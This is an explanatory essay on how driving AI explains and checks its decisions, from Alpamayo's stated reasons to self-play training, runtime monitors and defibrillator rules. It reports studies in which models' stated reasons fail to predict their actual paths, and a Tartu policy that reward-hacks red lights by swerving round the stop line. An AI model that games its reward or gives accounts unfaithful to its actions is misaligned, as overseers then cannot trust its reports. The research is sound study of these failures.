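Such a map looks convincing whenever the bright patch falls on something a driver would look at, so researchers needed a test that did not depend on appearance. Julius Adebayo and colleagues published one in 2018. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training. If researchers replace the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and a map that reflects what it had learned should change completely. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous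 Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) reports that many maps stayed the same in checks of this kind. They also stayed the same when researchers scrambled the labels used in training. A map that stays the same in these tests is probably tracing features of the image itself, such as the sharp edges of lane lines and pedestrians.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's training. Patapati and colleagues cite later work on driving networks in which Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, sometimes highlighted road edges that the policy never used. Even an accurate map that highlighted a white line would show only that the line affected the Tesla's path, not whether the network treated it as a barrier or as a guide to where the next lane began. Removing an object from the image is more informative. In one example that Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce, deleting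 a pedestrian changed the driving command from "stop" to "go."

Some networks produce a heat map and a verbal reason together. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) built one that chooses among four actions and 21 reasons. They score it on whether the action and reason both match human labels, counting only 33 sensible pairs, such as stopping for a traffic light. A high score shows that the network gives the reasons a human annotator would give, but not that those reasons caused the action. They could not have caused it in this design, because the network first computes the action and then feeds it into the part that selects the reason.

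### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about them and outputs a movement. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), are a prominent example for driving. In each cycle, the model receives the latest camera images and the car's recent motion. A language model then writes a short sentence such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead."

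A smaller network, called the action expert, plans the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Equations of motion convert these into positions over the next 6.4 seconds, using steps such as

new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.1 s

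The action expert receives the sentence along with the processed images and the car's motion. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the action expert may learn to ignore it and rely on the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes some other designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Engineers choose those designs partly because writing out a long argument takes too much time in traffic.

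Nvidia reports that one cycle took 99 milliseconds in road tests, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Researchers who ran a 10-billion-parameter version on a single data-centre processor needed 8 to 15 seconds per frame, in which time the same car would travel more than 100 metres. Nvidia's figure therefore depends on a much faster set-up, and results from the slower set-up may not fully apply to the car.

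The model first learns by imitation from 700,000 video segments, each paired with a sentence explaining what the driver did. People labelled some segments, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled others. To avoid hindsight, labellers could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, although they watched the next six seconds to see what the decision was. The drivers did not supply the reasons. A model trained on these sentences learns what a sensible observer would say about the scene, which may differ from what determines its own path.

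Imitation alone sometimes produces a sentence and a path that contradict each other, so Nvidia adds reinforcement learning. The model generates several pairs of sentence and path for the same scene, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely:

advantage of a pair = its reward − the average reward of the group

The reward has three parts. The first is a score from 0 to 5 that another large model gives the sentence for how well it matches a reference sentence. The second depends on how smooth the path is, how close it stays to the human driver's path and whether it leads to a collision. The third depends on whether the sentence and the path agree. A program converts the path into simple moves, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate," and infers the intended moves from the sentence. This part is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports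 that this training improved consistency by 37 per cent.

The reward for agreement between the model's stated reasoning and its action does not depend on why they agree. The model earns the full point if it writes "nudge left" and the action expert then goes left purely because of the images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. Nvidia has better evidence for functional reasoning. In simulations of 75 difficult scenarios, it reports 35 per cent fewer departures from the road and 25 per cent fewer close encounters. When Gammelli and Pavone had people evaluate a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths.

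### Explanations in fog and noise

If a driving model's explanation and its planned path have the same cause, they should change together when its camera images get worse. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo-R1 with 1,996 recorded driving clips. They ran each clip clean and then under eight disturbances: darkness, glare, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of image noise. The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons.

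The planned path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres when even one word changed. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so dividing by √64 gives a typical shift of only about 0.5 metres per point in the first case and 2.7 metres in the second. Both figures are distances between the model's two paths, whereas the average error against the path the human driver took rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to at most 2.30 metres, under the heaviest noise.

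In one case, the explanation changed from "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" to "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The model had lost track of the car in front, but its wording was as confident as before.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of Nvidia suggest using changed explanations as an alarm. Across all eight disturbances, the alarm would have caught 65 per cent of the large path changes, with false alarms in 10 per cent of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, false alarms rose to 27 per cent. The alarm also needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. They propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

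They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Fog that hides the car ahead can change both the sentence and the path without either affecting the other. To find out whether the words influence the path, researchers have to change the words and keep the images the same.

### Editing the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. In a typical false edit, "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right side became "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left. Since a model may react to any rewording, they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. The table gives the average shift in the path, in metres, for three of the models on the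 same 349 driving events.

| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the reason | under 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| rewrite it to give a different decision | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| use a reason from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| blank the cameras, for comparison | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

In Alpamayo-1.5, the newest Nvidia model in the test, a false reason moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, which shows that the words have some influence. But deleting the reason had almost no effect, so the model can plan its usual path without one. Removing the text affected AutoVLA, a model from another group, more than making it false did, which suggests that the content of its reasons matters little. In the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the reason to recommend the opposite action had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

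Comparing the two Alpamayo models also gives some evidence about reinforcement learning, which version 1.5 had received and the version of R1 in this test had not. The path of version 1.5 responded more to the text, but its own unedited reasons described its path no better than R1's did. When the text from Alpamayo-1.5 stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes (46 per cent). The figure for R1 was 59 of 121 (49 per cent), so in both models the stated direction predicted the path no better than chance. For AutoVLA, the stated direction matched the path in 66 of 74 scenes (89 per cent).

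This measure may understate how closely Alpamayo's path matches its stated moves. Some of those moves are brief nudges round an obstacle, after which the car returns to the middle of its lane, but Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. On a bend, following the road also moves the car to one side. It would be fairer to compare positions when the nudge should have been greatest. Still, if the stated direction were closely related to the path, some difference should remain at the end, and the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" in Alpamayo-1.5 were one centimetre apart.

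Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the camera images. The planned path did not always change with the reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right round a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its stated reason became "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but the planned path barely changed.

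*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) gives a similar result for a wider range of models. It contains 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for instance, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. The researchers also asked the models for the path the car should take if the scene were different. Models that answered the questions well were no better at this than those that answered badly, so a good answer about a pedestrian is little evidence that the car will respond correctly to one.

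### Searching a simulator for the cause of a crash

Engineers can also look for the conditions that made a network fail, without examining its internals or its stated reasons. They rerun a failure in a simulator many times, changing the scene each time. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can answer two different questions. An engineer who wants to reproduce a crash needs a sufficient set, the smallest group of objects that causes the same crash with everything else removed. Preventing the crash requires a necessary set, the smallest group whose removal from the full scene stops it.

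In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles and hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Does the car hit obstacle 6? |
|---|---|
| all of them | yes |
| only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| all except 3 | yes |
| all except 1 | yes |
| all except 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient set. Moving obstacle 3 would not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can have the same effect, but an engineer who saw only the sufficient set might expect it to. Obstacles 1 and 3 are a necessary set. Removing both prevents the crash, although they could not cause it on their own. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but would not explain why the car steered into that obstacle.

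With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible combinations, so Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut. Their program tries 50 random removals and notes which ones change the outcome. It then scores each obstacle:

responsibility = 1 ÷ size of the smallest necessary set that contains the obstacle

Obstacles 1 and 3 would each score one half. The program removes obstacles in order of their estimated scores until the crash disappears, then puts back any that made no difference. In every setting tested, this took fewer simulations than checking sets of obstacles from smallest to largest, though sometimes only slightly fewer. On one difficult track with 19 obstacles, it needed 2,076 simulations instead of 2,816.

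This method avoids the main weakness of written reasons, because each of its claims comes from a test of the actual controller. But a change that "stops that crash" may make the car hit something else instead, so an engineer still has to check that the changed scene is safe. The obstacles also stand still, unlike pedestrians and other drivers, and the results apply to the real car only if the simulated images affect the network as real ones would. For the Dutch Tesla, an engineer could repaint the solid line as a dashed one and rerun the scene. If the car changed lanes in the same way, the type of line probably made no difference, although the engineer still would not know whether the network had detected it.

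A batch of 400 runs took 7 to 27 minutes in these experiments. The search is too slow to use when a car is about to crash, so it is a tool for engineers and investigators.

### Which explanations could count as evidence

Safety standards for cars specify what a manufacturer's safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, must establish. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) asked which explanation methods could supply evidence for a safety case. They derived 19 criteria from three international standards documents and a guide to machine-learning safety, and scored six methods on each. They asked whether each method, even if carried out perfectly, would produce the right kind of output. For example, one standard calls for a chain of cause and effect, which might run from low sun to an overexposed image, a missed red light and a failure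 to brake. A heat map cannot contain such a chain, however accurate it is.

| Output | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| counterfactual example | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| ranked list of influences | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| reasons in words | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| heat map (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A causal model here is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an estimate of how much changing one variable affects the next. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that only causal methods can supply the required evidence when manufacturers identify hazards, choose training data or investigate incidents. For identifying hazards, a causal model scored 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method scored 3. For monitoring a car while it drives, reasons stated in words did as well as causal models.

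A causal model can give wrong results even though the rubric ranks it above a simple before-and-after comparison. When the researchers fitted a causal model to data from 1,996 driving clips, it initially found the effects of only three of the seven disturbances they had applied, while a before-and-after comparison detected all seven. They also tried to identify the disturbance from its effects on the system, and were right 30.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8 per cent of the time. An investigator would have learned more from the before-and-after comparison.

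The rubric also depends on how one reads the standards. The Nvidia employees who wrote it took "causal" in a strict mathematical sense and did the scoring themselves, and they accept that a looser reading would favour causal models less. The rubric is most useful for ruling out unsuitable evidence. If a manufacturer offers heat maps as proof of what caused a crash, a regulator can tell that they are the wrong kind of evidence without needing a causal model.

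### Whether passengers could use live explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations shown during a journey could improve safety directly, because a passenger or backup driver who reads a wrong reason can step in. Their example comes from researchers at the security company McAfee, who put a small black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that if the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", someone on board could have recognised the mistake and pressed an emergency stop button.

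In this case, a passenger would have time to intervene. At a brisk 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 11 seconds to get from 35 to 85 mph. Someone who takes a second to notice the message, almost two to read it, and another two to decide and press the button would act after about five seconds. By then the car would be doing about 57 mph, which is dangerous on a 35 mph road but far below 85. The passenger must also be looking at the screen and have some idea of the real limit, and an emergency stop in traffic risks a collision from behind. It would be simpler for the software to compare the sign with the speed limit on its map and not accelerate when they differ so much, which does not depend on anyone watching.

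The proposal fails when danger appears suddenly. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe "reactive critical" scenes, such as an oncoming car at close range, that leave too little time to react. Yet they recommend that explanations of sudden obstacles arrive within milliseconds, partly so that a person might take over. Faster delivery would not help, because most of the delay comes from the person. If two cars approach each other, each at 50 km/h, and first come into view 40 metres apart, they meet in 1.4 seconds, less time than it takes to read the speed-sign message.

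Live explanations also help only if they change when the car's behaviour goes wrong. In the data that Priyadershi and colleagues analysed, the stated reason changed in only 48 per cent of the cases with the largest path deviations. In the rest, a passenger would have read the same explanation as on a clear day. Even a passenger who was already uneasy might decide not to intervene because the explanation had not changed.

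Atakishiyev and colleagues also want cars to store their explanations, so that investigators can work out what happened when an empty car hits a pedestrian and nobody sees it. These explanations would be weak evidence if they came from a model whose stated direction matches its path only half the time. Investigators would learn more from the recorded camera images and the exact version of the software, because they could rerun the software on the images with the pedestrian removed and see whether the car had been responding to her.

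## Reinforcement learning in simulated traffic

Engineers use simulators to investigate crashes and to train driving policies by reinforcement learning. The same method can train the simulated traffic around a car to expose the car's weaknesses. In both cases someone has to write the reward, and a mistake in it can produce bad driving or a misleading test.

### How a simulated car learns

Training repeats a short cycle. The simulator describes the situation as a list of numbers called the state, such as the car's speed, its distance from the middle of the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. The policy picks an action, such as braking harder or steering slightly left. The simulator then moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and gives a reward. After many such steps, the training algorithm updates the policy so that actions which turned out better than expected become more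 likely:

advantage of an action = reward that followed − reward predicted beforehand

A second network, the critic, predicts how many points the car will earn. If the critic predicted 5 points at a junction and the car slowed down and earned 7, slowing down has an advantage of 2, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to slow down there. Most of the studies below limit the size of each update so that one lucky run cannot change the policy drastically.

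As an example of a reward, suppose a car approaches a parked van that may hide a pedestrian:

reward = progress − collision penalty × collisions − comfort penalty × hard braking

If the car keeps its speed, it earns 10 points for progress but hits someone in 1 run out of 100. If it slows down, it brakes hard once, earns 8 points for progress and hits someone in 1 run out of 10,000. If it stops behind the van, it also brakes hard once, but it earns no points for progress and never hits anyone. These risks are far higher than in real traffic, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

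| Choice | Collision 100, comfort 1 | Collision 1,000, comfort 1 | Collision 100,000, comfort 1 | Collision 1,000, comfort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 9 | 0 | −990 | 0 |
| slow down | 7 | 6.9 | −3 | −2.1 |
| stop and wait | −1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| what the car learns | keep speed | slow down | stop and wait | keep speed |

Only the second set of penalties produces sensible driving. If the collision penalty is too low, the time saved outweighs the penalty for occasionally injuring a pedestrian, and if it is far too high, the car never passes the van. In the last column, the collision penalty is reasonable, but the car still drives dangerously because the comfort penalty discourages braking too much. Uber's engineers made a similar tradeoff by hand when they suppressed hard braking in Tempe.

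Such mistakes are common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications and found several recurring faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward apart from those manual checks. One of these checks is whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, which is very hard to establish by hand for something as complex as driving.

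### Apple's self-play study

In self-play, the other road users in the simulator are copies of the policy in training, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this method at very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The run cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under about $8,000 in total.

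The policy never saw a human drive. Its main rewards and penalties were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| reaching a waypoint | +1 |
| collision | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −(0 to 0.1) |

The simulator drew the penalties at random for each road user and revealed them only to that road user. Some road users drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The researchers also made up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The policy therefore had to handle drivers whose intentions were hidden from it.

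Less obvious settings also affected what the policies learned. The algorithm counts a reward slightly less for each step the car must wait for it, which makes a policy favor sooner rewards. To keep careful policies from learning to run red lights, the researchers never let a light stay red for more than ten seconds in training.

They then tested one policy on three public benchmarks, without any further training on them.

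| Benchmark | Apple's policy | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These are strong results for a policy that had never seen the benchmarks' scenarios, although Apple's team devised the combined Waymax score itself. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recordings of real traffic, but a simple formula controlled the other vehicles in these tests, so good scores aren't evidence that the policy can negotiate with people. Apple's researchers reviewed all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenarios and judged that their policy could have avoided only five.

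In a separate test, copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously, drove every car, and the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements. The policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The test shows that the policy can cooperate with itself very reliably under these conditions.

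Gigaflow differs most from a real street in perception. The policy received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, while a real car has to work these out from camera, radar or laser signals. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added some noise and limited how many road users the policy could observe, but they did not explicitly simulate one object hiding another. The policy could therefore receive the position of a child behind a stopped car, as in Santa Monica, before any real sensor could detect her. The researchers acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and that their results do not yet show how the policy would perform on real roads.

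*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this gap with Gigapixel, a simulator that draws simple images of the traffic so that a policy can learn from pixels. Its designers argue that the images need not be photorealistic if they contain what the policy needs for planning.

### A loophole in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Apple's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes, where Apple's scored 92 to 99. The policies had about a tenth as many parameters as Apple's and at most 630 years of practice, so their low scores are weak evidence of what self-play can achieve, and their specific failures are more informative.

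In the Tartu simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for touching it. Some cars learned to run the red light without a penalty by swerving around the line into the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the policy collects the reward without doing what the designers wanted. It accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the Tartu researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA counts a car as running the light if it has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction. Apple's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward seems to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues cannot explain the difference.

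They also tested whether the policy followed priority rules at junctions. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the line and reran the scenarios, the outcome changed in only one. The test therefore gives little evidence that the line affected the cars' behaviour, though an observer might have said that a car stopped "because of the give-way line".

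A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people," and they add a small amount of human driving data to training. With pedestrians in Tartu, the policy stopped for only 39 per cent of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15 per cent of cases. Its reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians.

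### What companies train, and when training stops

Companies now use reinforcement learning for cars on public roads. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a training loop in which its driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. A second AI model, the Critic, looks for bad driving. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck developer, also trains its policy by self-play. Tesla's June 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's evidence for European regulators had emphasised imitation of human drivers. Waymo does not give the terms or weights of its reward, so outsiders cannot check it for loopholes like the one in Tartu.

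A deployed policy is normally fixed and does not learn on the road. Cars record what happens, engineers use the recordings to train a new version, and the company installs it after testing. Waymo says it releases new driving software only once its safety process has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk." If each car kept learning by trial and error, it would try untested actions around people, and its policy would soon differ from the one engineers had tested. But a fixed policy repeats its mistakes until the next update, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

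### Making rare crashes common

Each new version needs testing, but a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to establish a low death rate. Simulated miles are cheaper, yet most of them are also uneventful. Importance sampling deals with this by making dangerous events common in the simulation and then giving each resulting crash less weight:

weight = true probability of the event ÷ its probability in the simulation

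estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all crashes ÷ number of simulated drives

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 drive in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 drives. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 drives would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash at all. If engineers make the other car cut in on half the drives, they can expect 5,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

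500 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The method gives the right crash rate, with a sampling error of about 4 per cent. An ordinary simulation would need 50 million drives to produce 500 crashes, which is 5,000 times as many drives as this method needs.

The estimate includes only the dangers that the simulation can generate. If the same car also hits a child stepping out from behind a van on 1 drive in 50,000, its real crash rate is three times as high, but a simulation without children would still give 1 in 100,000. The weights also depend on how often the engineers believe drivers cut in. If drivers do so twice as often, the estimate will be half the true rate.

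### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Real traffic contains many vehicles that can each do something dangerous at any moment, so engineers cannot easily choose by hand which events to make common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this problem by training the surrounding traffic to determine when a vehicle should make a dangerous move. Most vehicles behaved normally most of the time, which let the researchers calculate the weight of each crash.

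Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful, so the attacker learns nothing from it. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and trained attackers only on the critical ones, which is why they call the method "dense". These attackers learned to cause crashes, while those trained on all the data did not.

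On a simulated two-lane highway, the new method made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent as in normal traffic, and after weighting, the crash rates matched those from 234 million ordinary test drives. The method needed 91,000 drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes had very unequal weights, which makes the estimate noisier.

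Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Across all their experiments, the method sped up testing by about 1,000 to 100,000 times. But they varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as the weather.

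Engineers can also search for crashes without estimating how often they happen. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attackers only for causing a crash, three vehicles boxed the car in during one run. Engineers could learn from that run, but such an attack may be so unlikely that preparing for it would make the car worse at ordinary driving. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) therefore penalises the simulated traffic for straying too far from normal behaviour. It also criticises earlier importance-sampling methods for commonly relying on simplified traffic models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

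Waymo (2026) has widened the search further with a generative model that produces artificial camera and laser-scanner data for situations its fleet has never encountered. Tests with this data can reveal perception failures, which Gigaflow could not, but they cannot provide a crash rate by themselves because nobody knows how often an event happens if no car has recorded it.

### A monitor in place of a human watcher

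A learned policy will sometimes be wrong on the road, however good the testing. Ullrich and colleagues argue that, without a human supervisor, either the AI components must never make errors or a monitoring component must detect the errors and intervene. Nobody can guarantee error-free components, so driverless cars need a runtime monitor, which checks each plan before the car carries it out and can switch to a fallback, such as braking in the lane.

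The switch has to happen while the fallback can still work. For a stationary obstacle, a simple rule is to brake as soon as the clear distance ahead falls to

speed × (time between checks + brake delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h, with ten checks a second and the same brakes as in the earlier pedestrian example, this comes to 19.4 metres. Engineers can prove that the car will stop in time if the monitor knows where the obstacle is and the brakes perform as assumed, but they cannot prove anything comparable about a network with millions of adjustable numbers. The proof no longer applies on a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, where the car would need about 30 metres. Braking in the lane can also be dangerous on a motorway, so one fallback is not enough for every road.

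PlusAI's trucks generate several possible paths, and a safety layer rejects any that fail checks for collisions and other basic constraints. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". But that layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is harder to verify than a braking formula. If Waymo was already using the layer in autumn 2025, it failed to stop the cars from illegally passing school buses.

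### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also check whether the policy is facing something it has not learned to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the gaps with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images, and the network may fail to learn another sign despite enough examples. Inputs can also change because night falls, a camera blurs or its mounting comes loose.

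The simplest detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data:

unfamiliarity = |value − training average| ÷ standard deviation

If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 30 is 4.5 standard deviations below the average, and the monitor might raise an alarm for anything more than 3 away. More advanced detectors apply the same idea to the numbers inside the network. None of these methods measures danger directly, so they can flag a harmless advertisement that looks very unusual and miss an ordinary picture of a pedestrian that the network misreads.

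### False alarms and shared blind spots

A monitor that checks the car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If only 1 check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car will brake needlessly about once every three hours, and the driver behind may run into it. If real emergencies occur once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real emergency. Engineers can reduce this number by requiring three alarms in a row, but that delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Uber made the same compromise in Tempe with a much longer pause of one second.

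A monitor is also much less useful if it fails in the same situations as the main system:

chance that both miss = chance that the main system misses × chance that the monitor then also misses

Suppose the main system misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only 1 time in 10 million. But if half of the main system's misses come from camera glare that also blinds the monitor, both miss about 1 in 20,000, and the monitor catches only about half of the main system's misses. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but its 2025 description says a single underlying model produces both the planned paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The two may therefore miss some of the same hazards, and Waymo has not published how often they fail together.

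An attentive human backup reacts slowly but senses and understands the scene differently from the automated system. The closest substitute is a monitor with its own sensors and separately designed software. The Uber car in Tempe had such a monitor, Volvo's emergency braking, but it was off because it was incompatible with Uber's driving system. Engineers who add an independent monitor therefore also have to make sure that it does not interfere with the main system.

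## The implantable defibrillator and its readable rule

An implantable defibrillator also acts without a human backup, but its controller is more like a braking formula than a neural network. The device sits under the skin of the chest, and a wire usually connects it to the heart. It treats two dangerous rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they only quiver. Doctors choose the numbers in the rule for when to treat, and anyone with the list of settings can read the rule.

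### From heartbeat to shock

The device measures the interval between one ventricular beat and the next, which gives the heart rate:

beats per minute = 60,000 ÷ interval in milliseconds

An interval of 300 milliseconds between heartbeats means 200 beats a minute. Doctors divide the fast rates into zones, each with its own treatment. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* explains that the company's devices compare each new interval with the threshold for every zone and keep track of the last ten intervals. One short interval proves little, so a device waits until enough recent intervals are short. The protocol in *Prospective study of continuous rhythm monitoring* requires 30 of the last 40 intervals to be short.

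Rate alone cannot distinguish ventricular tachycardia from a fast rhythm that begins in the atria, the heart's upper chambers, and is usually less dangerous, so devices can also check other features. One patient's device, described in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks*, compared the shape of each beat with that of his normal beat and looked for a match of at least 60 per cent in five of eight beats. It also checked whether the fast rhythm had started suddenly, which is typical of ventricular tachycardia but not of exercise, and whether the intervals between beats were regular, because they are irregular in atrial fibrillation.

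If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device often tries fast pacing before a shock. Many ventricular tachycardias are electrical waves that circle a scar, and a well-timed pulse can block the wave's path. A standard burst has eight pulses, spaced at 88 per cent of the interval between beats, according to *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia*. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with 634 patients in which pacing painlessly ended about 70 per cent of fast ventricular tachycardias.

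The table lists the steps for a rhythm of 250 beats a minute that pacing does not stop. The charging time comes from a case published by the American College of Cardiology. The order of the steps varies somewhat between manufacturers.

| Step | Typical setting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| detect the rhythm | 30 short intervals | 7.2 s |
| charge for a shock, and try pacing meanwhile | 35 joules | 6.2 s |
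| check that the fast rhythm continues | 5 beats | 1.2 s |
| shock | 35 joules | about 0.01 s |

The whole sequence takes about 15 seconds. Even a patient who is still awake cannot see the signal the device is analysing. Remote review by a cardiologist would need a live connection and someone on duty around the clock for years, in case of an event that may never happen.

### Shocks that follow the rule

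*Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose device counted 12 consecutive intervals of 270 to 289 milliseconds, all in the fibrillation zone, in less than 3.5 seconds. The fast rhythm stopped by itself while the device was charging, but the device still delivered a 36-joule shock. His doctors found no fault in the device or the wire. The article's subtitle points to a zone of slower rates that the doctors had set up only for monitoring, but that did "more than monitor".

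In the American College of Cardiology's case, the device applied a clear rule to a wrong heart rate because it counted each ventricular beat twice. A heart beating 110 times a minute would appear to beat 220 times, well inside a typical fibrillation zone. The patient did have an abnormal ventricular rhythm, but not fibrillation. The device withheld its first shock, then counted double again, recharged and delivered the second.

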